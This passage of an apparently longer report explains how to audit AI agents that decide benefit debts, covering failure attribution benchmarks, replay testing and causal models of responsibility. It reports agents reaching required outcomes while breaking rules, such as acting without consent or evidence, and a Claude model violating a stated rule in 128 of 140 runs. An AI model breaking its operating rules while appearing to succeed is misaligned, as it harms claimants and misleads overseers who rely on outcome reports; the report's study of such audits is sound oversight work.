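An audit should score process and outcome separately. On BABA-Bench, the 14 models reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921, or 28%, they broke at least one rule on the way. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent. In 126 it acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something the case prohibited. (Some runs had more than one of these faults.)

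*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found the same problem in simulated airline and shop customer service, where 27% to 78% of reported successes concealed a violation. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four runs. With violating runs disqualified, no model completed more than 24% of tasks in all four. These figures are rougher than BABA-Bench's because GPT-5, one of the models tested, also judged most of the violations. The paper also reports faults in the customer-service benchmark, some of which produced successes by accident.

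The seriousness of the violations matters as much as their number. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a rule that an agent must not write to the user and use a tool in the same message. A Claude model broke it in 128 of 140 runs, often with no effect on the result. But accepting an employer's record just once without checking the tax number can put a stranger's wages on someone's file. Auditors should grade violations by the harm they could do to a person, even if they did none in the case audited, and report the serious ones separately.

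### Comparing the agent with human caseworkers

A 5% error rate may be better or worse than people achieved before. Official statistics give some idea of how often people err, although they measure different things. The US Department of Agriculture reports a payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the food-benefit programme SNAP in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). The rate was 10.93% the year before, and the department notes that it does not measure fraud (USDA, 2025). For Great Britain, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) separates "official error", meaning the government's own mistakes and delays, from errors and fraud by claimants.

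| Benefit | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | Money overpaid or underpaid | 10.62% |
| Universal Credit | Money overpaid through official error | 0.8% |
| Universal Credit | Money underpaid through official error | 0.4% |
| Pension Credit | Money overpaid through official error | 2.0% |
| Pension Credit | Money underpaid through official error | 1.3% |
| Universal Credit | Claims overpaid or underpaid for any reason | 24 in 100 |

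The SNAP rate combines officials' mistakes with other causes, so the table does not show that American caseworkers are about nine times as error-prone as British ones. Universal Credit overpayments from all causes, including fraud, are 8.5% of spending. Adding the 0.4% underpaid gives 8.9%, which is much closer to the American figure.

Most of these rates are shares of money, while an audit of an agent usually counts cases. Suppose the income-review agent wrongly raises a debt of $1,950 in 5% of its 100,000 cases, for a total of $9.75 million. If all 100,000 people received the full $600 a fortnight for a year, the benefit would cost $1.56 billion, and the errors would be 0.6% of spending. The agency could then claim that its agent makes fewer errors than the people who run Universal Credit, even though 5,000 people have false debts. The official rates also leave out what DWP calls procedural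 errors, which are failures to follow procedure that either don't change the payment or let a claimant's mistake through, so the rates can serve only as a baseline for outcomes.

The cases differ too, because DWP and the American states sample benefits in payment, most of which are straightforward, while the income-review agent handles only files with a discrepancy. People also do badly on disputed files. In Michigan, the unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings involving staff and overturned 47.5% of them.

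The fairest way to compare the agent with caseworkers is to give both the same cases. An agency could have each handle the same 1,000 randomly chosen reviews independently, then ask experts to score the results without telling them who produced each one. Suppose the agent alone is wrong in 60 reviews and the caseworkers alone are wrong in 30. The agent's error rate is then 3 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The caseworkers should have their normal time and tools. If the agency gives them ten minutes a file when they used to have an hour, the agent will look better than it is.

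## Finding the step where a case went wrong

An agency that learns its agent is wrong in 5% of cases still doesn't know what to change. To find out, auditors need to identify which step, and which agent or person, caused a wrong outcome. This is called failure attribution. They can read the case record themselves, have a language model search it, or rerun the case with one step corrected.

### The decisive error

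Most research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be the result of a trajectory τ, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps follow from the change. This gives a new trajectory, τ(t). The mistake at step t passes the test if

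Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

A step can be the decisive error only if the case failed and correcting that step alone would have made it succeed. If several steps qualify, the decisive error is the earliest one, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

In Elena Ruiz's case, the false debt of $1,950 appears at step 7, but the wrong earnings entered the file at step 4.

| Step | Correction | Would the outcome have been right? |
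|---|---|---|
| 2. Match records | Check the tax number | No, because the match was already right |
| 3. Retrieve earnings | Request the date the job ended | Yes, if the agent then used the date |
| 4. Assign earnings | Find out when she worked before filling in any fortnight | Yes |
| 5. Compare | None, because the arithmetic was correct | No |
| 6. Write to Ruiz | Ask in Spanish when the job ended | Only if she replied |
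| 7. Decide | Refuse to treat silence as agreement | Yes |

The agent never requested the end date, so which step was the decisive error depends on whether that omission was a mistake. An auditor who thinks it was will name step 3, while one who thinks the annual total was a reasonable first request will name step 4. If the agent had retrieved the end date and averaged the wages anyway, step 4 would clearly be the decisive error. Opening the case at step 1 is also debatable, since the tax figure left it possible that Ruiz had worked while on the benefit. The formula cannot settle these questions, because it can be applied only after someone has decided which actions were mistakes.

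The definition is also unclear about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even the careless match at step 2 decisive, because any later mistakes would be corrected too. The test makes sense only if the later steps are the ones the agent itself would have taken, and finding out what those are requires rerunning the case.

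### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It has 184 records of failed attempts to answer questions with known answers, often by searching the web. Teams of agents assembled by an algorithm produced 126 of the records, and a hand-built system with longer records produced the other 58. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per record, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

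The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same steps in three ways. In the first, the model reads the whole record at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In the third, a binary search, it picks the half of the record it thinks contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. An eight-step case takes three such choices, and after one wrong choice the search can no longer find the decisive step.

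In Ruiz's case, the step-by-step method could wrongly stop at the match by name and date of birth, which broke a rule but did no harm.

The table gives the share of correct answers when the model did not have the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated | Agent, hand-built | Exact step, generated | Exact step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
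| Whole record at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated records, all three methods found the exact step less often than random guessing would. The headline results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are averages that include tests in which the model did have the right answer. With the right answer, the step-by-step method's score on generated records rose from 15.3% to 25.5%, so there is good reason to work out the correct debt before searching for the error.

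The methods did better in aggregate. On the hand-built system, all three matched the experts on which agent caused failures most often, although each identified the wrong step in most individual records.

### Methods since then

Methods have since improved on these scores, and much of the progress has come from tracing how information passes from one step to another. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps, so that the agent's faulty reasoning does not influence the search. The model then labels the links between suspicious steps, according to whether a later step builds on an earlier one, repeats it, corrects it or never uses it. In Ruiz's case, this should rule out the calculator at step 5 as the source of the error, because it only carried forward the $500 from step 4. Finally, the model judges, without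 rerunning the task, whether correcting each remaining step would have produced the right result.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also maps which steps used which earlier results. It splits long records into segments and gives the model one segment in full with summaries of the others. With GLM-5.2 as the model, it found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When records and the responsible agent in 72.3%. These appear to be the best results of autumn 2026 on the full benchmark. *CoLFA* (November 2026), which is designed to locate the step more accurately at a lower cost, may soon surpass them.

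On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same method found 80.3% of the faulty steps in 300 text records. This result is less impressive than it looks, because simply giving the whole record to the same model finds 69.7%. The benchmark's failures also come from errors deliberately inserted into runs, which makes them tidier than most real cases.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. Its software derives written constraints, tests every step against them and logs each violation with the evidence. A model then uses the log to pick the critical step. When Deng and colleagues reran this method with three 2026 models, it found 36% to 40% of the critical steps in Who&When. Despite the lower score, the method suits benefits work because many of the rules are already written and an appeals officer can check each logged violation. For Ruiz, the log would contain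 the match without a tax number and the averaged earnings. It would miss the failure to request the end date unless someone had written a rule requiring that request.

Some methods avoid expert labels, which are expensive. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 successful trajectories and had it score each step of a failed one by how far it departed from the usual pattern. This method runs at least 200 times faster than prompting a large model. An agency has plenty of closed cases to train on, but it would have to verify that they were decided correctly. If it counted every case without an appeal as a success, and the agent had wrongly averaged wages in all of them, the model would score averaging as normal.

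*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns to find faulty steps from failed trajectories, without labels for those steps. Later steps often look worse than the one that caused the trouble. For example, an unanswered demand for 26 payslips looks worse than a missing date earlier in the case. The method therefore passes suspicion of a late step back to the earlier steps it relied on. It still needs some labelled cases to choose its settings.

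Strong general models now find the step that went wrong about as well without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Method | Exact step, generated | Exact step, hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency search (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Learning from failed trajectories (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
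| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The studies tested different portions of the benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the hand-built records are all multiples of 1/28, so the 39.3% is probably 11 records out of 28. Even the best of these methods misses the exact step in nearly half of the generated records and most of the hand-built ones.

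### What happens inside the models

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the faulty step from the numbers inside a model as it processes a record. They did this with smaller models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen 7B, identified the faulty step in at most 14.3% of generated records across three prompting styles. A probe on the same model identified it in 47.6%.

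The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". Some parts of the model focus on the faulty step and others produce the written answer. The researchers narrowed the gap by connecting the two, which raised Qwen 7B's score to 30.2%.

The name may overstate what the probes do, because they were trained on the experts' labels and may partly have learned what labelled steps in this benchmark tend to look like. That explanation is hard to dismiss, since a probe reached 36.5% even on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The result gives auditors reason to expect better tools, but a probe outputs only a step number, without reasons that an official could check or a claimant could challenge.

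### Testing a suspect step by replay

A replay can test what all these methods only infer. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, set out a procedure that auditors could adapt:

1. Restore the case to its exact state before the suspect step, in a copy that cannot send letters or take money.
2. Replace the agent's action with a correct one.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end without help, and repeat this several times.
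4. Restore the case again, put back the original action and run it the same number of times.
5. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the corrected one.

Suppose 18 of 20 runs end without a debt when auditors have the agent request the end date at step 3, compared with 2 of 20 with the original request. The correction raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, or 80 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Results from only a few runs can mislead. If the correction made no difference and every run had an even chance of success, five runs with the correction and five without it would still differ by three or more successes about 11% of the time.

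The runs with the original action matter because an agent may do better on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis studied agents handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a retailer's simulated back office. When they restarted failed cases at a random step and corrected nothing, 27.7% of the runs succeeded. They then asked 13 models to propose one corrected action for each of 62 failures. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For five of the failures, no model proposed a correction that worked.

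A correction that works does not always identify the cause. In one 44-step refund case, correcting an email at step 43 led to success in 5 of 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 with the original. Looking up an order at step 34 led to success in 3 of 5, compared with none without the lookup. Similarly, changing the decision at step 7 to "no debt" would repair Ruiz's case every time but leave the averaging unchanged. Auditors should test the suspect steps in order and report the first whose correction has a clear effect.

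Auditors can also measure the chance of a correct outcome after every step, as Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Suppose that, in reruns of Ruiz's case, the chance is 70% before step 3, 30% after it and 5% after step 4. Step 3 then lowered the chance by 40 percentage points and step 4 by 25, so auditors have to consider how to divide responsibility between the two steps, which the next section covers.

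Shen and colleagues found this kind of gradual loss to be common. In 30 of the 47 failed attempts by an agent to fix software that they studied, no single step accounted for half of the loss. They needed about 331 reruns per attempt, and in simulations even this much testing identified the exact step only 28% of the time. They could more easily find the point after which the agent had almost no chance of recovering, and did so for all 47 attempts.

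Their results also cast doubt on the labels that benchmarks use for scoring. Four models had marked the first mistake in each attempt, but at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The same was true at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had marked. A method can therefore score well by agreeing with labels that do not mark the cause of the failure.

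### Where replay breaks down

Some cases cannot be replayed. Even with frozen software and no outside connections, Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs exactly. Government systems that change every day will probably be harder to restore, unless the agency kept the copies described in the section on records.

A restored case can also look right but behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed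 the differences. These differences didn't change the final results, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed them. Auditors should first replay some cases with nothing changed and compare them with the original records, step by step.

No one can rerun a citizen's reply either. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method for chatbots that changes one of the model's answers and then reuses the user's later messages. This is reasonable if the user would have written the same things anyway. In Ruiz's case, whether auditors need her reply depends on which step they correct. If the agent gets the end date at step 3, it can close the case without writing to her, so her reply doesn't matter. But if auditors correct the letter at step 6, they have to assume her answer, as the section on records explained.

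An auditor could run the case twice, once with a helpful reply and once with none, and report both results. Having a language model play the claimant would produce a single answer, but that answer could depend on the choice of model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested software that detected failures from the text of simulated customer service conversations. When a different model played the customer, the software's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For letters, an agency would learn more by introducing the corrected version one office at a time and comparing reply rates. That would measure the average effect, but not what Ruiz would have done.

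### From benchmarks to benefit cases

The benchmarks contain failed runs, and the model searching them is usually told that something went wrong. If an auditor gives it an ordinary case, it may report an error that didn't happen. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs in with the failures, and the two newest models they used as judges each reported a mistake in eight of them. At that rate, a search through 95,000 correctly decided income reviews would flag 76,000. Some of those flags might be harmless process errors, but there would be too many for anyone to read. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from plain pages under the same instructions, each flagged at most one of the ten.

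High scores can also come from the way people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures in some sets of customer-service records. In most of those failures the agent had given up too early and, by convention, the labellers marked the last step as the error. An agency that buys an attribution tool should ask how much more accurate it is than this rule.

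In one large set of those failures, only 11.1% had a step after which the right result was no longer possible. By that standard, Ruiz's case has no decisive step before the official's approval, because the official could still have rejected the debt.

Experts do not always agree on the step either. Researchers measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators working separately reached 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78 for the step in software tasks, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 in simulated customer service. Models' labels also differ. For *ReCast* (2026), three models labelled 1,496 failures, and 384 needed manual review.

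*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement about which step went wrong as information worth keeping, and auditors should too. If two benefits experts disagree whether the error was at step 3 or step 4, the agency may never have specified what evidence the agent must collect before it assigns earnings.

The biggest difference from the benchmarks is that a wrong benefit decision may never come to light. If Ruiz repays the $1,950 without complaint, her case will look like a success. Auditors who study only successful appeals will miss errors made against people who don't appeal. People who could not read the letter are probably less likely to appeal, which would make errors at step 6 seem rarer than they are. Attribution should therefore start from the wrong cases in a random sample.

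### Dividing the work between software and experts

In the previous section's example, experts found 91 wrong outcomes in a sample of 1,825 cases. If each record takes 27 minutes to read, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' experts, reading all 91 would take about 41 hours. Automated search would save little time at this stage, and it makes too many errors to replace the reading. It becomes useful when the agency wants to know what happened in all 5,000 or so wrong cases a year, because people would need more than 2,200 hours to read them.

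The experts have already worked out the correct outcome of each sampled case, so they should start by writing down the step they suspect. The software then takes the case record and the correct outcome, checks every step against the written rules, and proposes up to three suspect steps with evidence for each. If its proposals differ from the expert's choice, a second expert reads the original records. How often the software finds the step the experts settle on shows how far the agency can rely on it for cases nobody has read.

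Replay is best kept for disputed steps and for errors that seem to recur. If the 91 cases fall into ten groups, each with similar errors, auditors could test two suspect steps in one case from each group. With 20 corrected and 20 original runs per step, this would take 800 reruns. Measuring every step of all 91 cases at Shen and colleagues' rate would take about 30,000.

Once a replay has confirmed a cause, ordinary software can search the other records for signs of it, as described earlier for averaged wages. Experts then check a sample of the matches, because some of the people flagged really did earn the same amount every fortnight. The audit form should let experts answer "no single step" when the evidence points to several.

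## Dividing responsibility when several steps and people contributed

Auditors can find a decisive error only if correcting one step would have corrected the outcome. Sometimes two errors would each have produced a false debt on their own, so correcting just one would not have prevented it. Auditors who look for a single decisive error then end up blaming whoever signed last.

### Two errors and a signature

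David Lee, another invented claimant, has the same work history as Elena Ruiz ($13,000 from July to December, then no earnings while on the benefit), so he owes nothing. At step 2, the income-review agent matches him by name and date of birth. It finds his wages but also adds those of a different David Lee, who earned $600 a fortnight from January to June. At step 4, it spreads both men's wages evenly over the year. An official approves the resulting debt of $3,900 without opening any records.

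| What is corrected | Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | False debt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $800 | $3,900 |
| The match only | $500 | $1,950 |
| The averaging only | $600 | $2,600 |
| Both agent errors | $0 | None |
| The approval only | $800 | None, because the official rejects it |

The last row assumes that an official who opened the records would have seen that something was wrong.

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. Lee would still have had a false debt if either the wrong match or the averaging alone had been avoided. He would not have had one without the approval, so only the approval passes the test, and it is also the decisive error.

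*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a labelling rule that produces this result. If a later component is explicitly responsible for catching an earlier mistake, annotators attribute the failure to the step where that component missed it. In Lee's case, an agency following this rule would retrain an official and leave both software faults in place.

### Actual causation

Computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round this problem in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001. Their method describes a situation with variables, and equations that link them. For Lee there are three variables, each true or false: the wrong match (M), the averaging (A) and the unchecked approval (R). The equation for a false debt is

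false debt = (M or A) and R

Halpern and Pearl still ask whether the outcome depends on a particular act, but they allow the question under a changed set of circumstances, called a contingency. Suppose the agent had not averaged. The false debt would then depend on the wrong match, so the match is a cause. By the same reasoning the averaging is a cause, and so is the approval. (Further conditions stop people from using far-fetched contingencies to turn anything into a cause.)

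*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened the rule so that other variables may only be held at the values they actually had. Under this definition, the two agent errors together are one cause of Lee's debt, and each is "part of a cause", while the approval is a cause by itself. Halpern gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. The newer definition treats the lightning and the match together as one cause of that fire, but would treat each as a full cause if the fire had needed both.

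Lawyers may know a similar idea, the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with this approach. Under the test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The wrong match and the approval form one such set, and the averaging and the approval form another.

These definitions also deal with a common excuse. Suppose two officials work from the same queue and either would have approved Lee's debt without checking it. The one who got to the file first can say that a colleague would have signed it anyway, and under the but-for test this excuse works. Under Halpern and Pearl's account, the official who signed is a cause and the colleague is not, just as a child whose stone breaks a bottle is the cause even if another child's stone was right behind it.

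The answers depend on how the auditor describes the case. If the auditor describes the outcome as "a debt of $3,900" rather than "a false debt", each agent error passes even the but-for test, because correcting either one changes the amount. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective in this sense. Auditors should therefore write down the outcome and the possible faults before they test anything.

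### Degrees of responsibility

A list of causes gives no sense of how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote was critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes is critical and the degree is 1.

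Lee's false debt already depends on the approval, so N is 0 and the approval's degree of responsibility is 1. The wrong match would become critical only if the agent stopped averaging. That is one change, so N is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The averaging also has a degree of 1/2. The three degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole, which would add up to 1.

They also have the awkward consequence that the agent's second mistake halves its responsibility for the first. If the agent had only averaged Lee's wages, that error would have had a degree of 1.

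People seem to reason roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which a version of this model was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility within a group. The experiments are evidence about people's intuitions and don't settle whether an agency should discipline anyone on the basis of those intuitions.

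### Shapley shares

To get figures that add up to 1, auditors can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory designed to divide the proceeds of cooperation. They start with a case that has no faults, add the faults one at a time, and give full credit to the one that turns the outcome into a false debt. They repeat this for every possible order of the faults and average each fault's credit.

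| Order in which the faults are added | Fault that completes the false debt |
|---|---|
| Match, averaging, approval | Approval |
| Averaging, match, approval | Approval |
| Match, approval, averaging | Approval |
| Averaging, approval, match | Approval |
| Approval, match, averaging | Match |
| Approval, averaging, match | Averaging |

The approval completes the debt in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each agent error gets 1/6.

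The figures look exact, but they change with choices that the auditor has to make.

| What the auditor assumes | Wrong match | Averaging | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is any false debt | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| The outcome is the amount of the debt | 28% | 19% | 53% |
| The agent's two errors count as one fault | 50% for both | | 50% |
| A second official must also approve, and does so unseen | 8% | 8% | 83% for both officials |

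The last row should worry an auditor most, because an agency could halve the agent's share of responsibility by requiring a second careless signature, without improving the agent.

All four rows also treat every order as equally likely, although in real cases the approval always comes last. They assume that the official could have stopped the debt, and they leave out anyone whose conduct the auditor did not list, such as a manager who gave officials only one minute per file.

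Replay can supply the figures for errors by the agent. Three faults have eight possible combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 160 reruns. With 25 steps there are more than 33 million combinations, so auditors should first narrow the list to a few suspect steps. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) instead estimates the shares from a random sample of step orderings. In an artificial test where a failure needed two bad steps, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. The shares added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

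Shah's method reruns a step with the same agent instead of correcting it, which suits occasional errors. But if the agent averages wages every time, a rerun of step 4 will average them again, and that step's share of responsibility will come out near zero. For systematic errors, auditors need to substitute the correct action. They can't rerun the official's decision, so the share assigned to the approval depends on what they assume a proper check would have found.

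### Why the figures do not measure blame

None of these calculations uses what anyone knew, intended or had a duty to do. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative courses of action out of their definitions. They separately define a "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting, given what they knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten members, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person with the live bullets is fully responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

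Suppose 12% of the debts the agent proposes are false, and the official knows this. An official who approves a debt without looking at it then has a degree of blame of about 0.12, although their degree of responsibility for Lee's debt is 1. An official who had been told that the agent never makes mistakes would have almost no blame. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what a person should have known, so auditors need to find out what the agency told its officials about the error rate.

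### Experiments with several decision-makers

A group of researchers around Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic has studied these measures where several people or programs act in turn. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) looked at blame for a team's poor average performance. They proved that no method can do all of the following:

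- distribute the whole loss
- treat equal contributors equally
- give nothing to those who contributed nothing
- never give someone more blame for performing better

Shapley shares fail the last of these. The researchers showed this in a simulated grid where one program moved a figure and another, much like a reviewer, could override the move but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding program's blame was not lowest when it acted on an accurate model of its partner. An agency that tied officials' appraisals to Shapley shares could therefore reward worse reviewing.

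Another test had four programs. When at least two of them had to change course for the team to succeed, a method that examined each program separately blamed none of them, which is the but-for problem again. The study also made the programs' behaviour uncertain. Calculating blame from a best guess typically gave a program too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The study's alternative assigns the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. Auditors with patchy records of what an official did should do the same.

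In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) turned to single outcomes. They argued that an action should count as part of a cause only if the decision-maker would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. For example, if the agent had matched Lee correctly, it would have seen one wage record at step 4 instead of two, so its averaging is a background condition, not part of the cause. They also changed the scoring so that an agent's own further mistakes no longer reduce its responsibility.

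They tested this on 250 simulated games in which teams of two bid cards for prizes. One five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 different explanations, and which teammate got more of the responsibility depended on how much of the information in those explanations the method used. Correcting older definitions changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The researchers knew every player's strategy and every chance event, which no auditor will know. They also searched all the alternatives, which is slow. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) tried to speed up this search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*.

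The experiment most similar to an official checking an agent comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated an AI that recommends sepsis treatments and a clinician who can override it. In 600 failed treatments, they found 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have saved the patient. They then measured how much of each action's effect passed through the later choices of the clinician and of the AI. The more the clinician trusted the AI, the less of the effect passed through the clinician's choices, and none did when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

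In Lee's case, by contrast, the official who accepts everything gets 2/3. Both results are correct because they measure different things. The sepsis study measures how a change spreads through people's later reactions, so someone who never reacts passes nothing on. The Shapley calculation for Lee compares what happened with what would have happened if the official had done the job properly. An auditor who reported a figure like the sepsis study's as "the reviewer's responsibility" would clear the reviewers who do nothing.

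Triantafyllou and colleagues also worked out how such a figure might be used to assign blame. In one simulated case, overriding the AI would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. If the clinician should have foreseen the patient's reaction but not the AI's later recommendations, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame. Simulation cannot settle what the clinician should have foreseen, because that is a judgment about professional duty.

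### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Large organisations had this difficulty long before they had AI. Political theorist Dennis Thompson calls it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that people still look for individuals to blame when things go wrong. In a 1980 article, Thompson rejected holding either whoever is at the top or the whole organisation responsible, because both approaches distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they acted willingly, and then to examine their excuses.

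Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a stricter test. A party is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If no party could have, there is a responsibility gap. If several could have, responsibility is diffuse and each can blame the others.

Suppose one company built the matching tool, another built the earnings tool, and no official has to approve. Neither company could have guaranteed that Lee got no false debt, because the other's error would have been enough to cause one. This gap has the same structure as Jiang and Naumov's example of a prisoner who is spared only if both a clemency board and a governor agree, so that when both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

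An agency can formally close this gap by adding an official who signs off. The official can always refuse, so by this test the official alone is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank was full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, while the control room's design and the managers who had cut corners on maintenance got less attention. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident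 worse, but argues that they acted on wrong information in conditions that others had set.

Elish's evidence comes from accidents and press coverage, so it cannot show how often benefits officials take the blame for an agent, but it suggests what to check. An official who sees only a summary is in a similar position to an operator reading the wrong tank. Auditors should find out whether the official could open the employer's records, had time to read them, and could reject a debt without being penalised for missing a target.

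### Who has to answer

The agent can cause a debt, but it is software, so only people and organisations have duties. Their exact duties depend on the statute, the contracts and staff instructions. The integrator in the table is the company that connects the model to the agency's data and tools.

| Party | What it controls | Duties an auditor should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Whether to approve | To check the required evidence, and report when this is impossible |
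| Agency | Whether to use the agent, its instructions, staffing and remedies | To have a lawful basis for every debt, provide a real review and correct mistakes |
| Model supplier | The model and its updates | To disclose known limits and give notice of changes |
| Integrator | Connections, fixed checks and testing | To build the agency's rules into the software and repair faults |

One view is that the agency must always answer to the person affected. Only the agency has the legal power to raise the debt, and it chose the suppliers. Lee has no contract with any of them and probably doesn't know their names. If he had to work out whether the matching tool or the model was at fault, he would face an even heavier burden of proof than Robodebt placed on people.

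The argument for sharing liability with suppliers is that they often control the part that failed. An agency can't repair a model it rents, and a supplier that never pays for errors has less reason to prevent them. Jiang and Naumov suggest that legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. In government, those would be the agency and its suppliers.

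Separating who answers for a decision from who pays for it resolves much of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, especially with the question of who must pay compensation. The agency can explain the decision to Lee, cancel the debt and compensate him in full before it settles any dispute with the integrator, then recover the cost from the integrator if the contract allows it.

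Under this arrangement, a small agency may be unable to get a large supplier to accept liability, leaving taxpayers to pay for the supplier's mistake. Saying "the agency takes responsibility" can also become the kind of collective answer that Thompson criticised, where no one in particular faces consequences. In Robodebt, investigators had to look at individual officials to establish who had misled whom. The agency's duty to answer to Lee should therefore add to, not replace, any finding about officials or suppliers.

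### A form for findings

Auditors should record separately what caused the error, who breached a duty and who could have prevented the error, because each finding needs different evidence. Logs and replays help to establish the cause. Breach depends on the law, the contract and staff instructions, and the power to prevent the error depends on access rights, time and authority.

Suppose the audit of Lee's case finds that managers expected officials to approve 60 debts an hour, and that the approval screen had no link to employers' records. The form could read:

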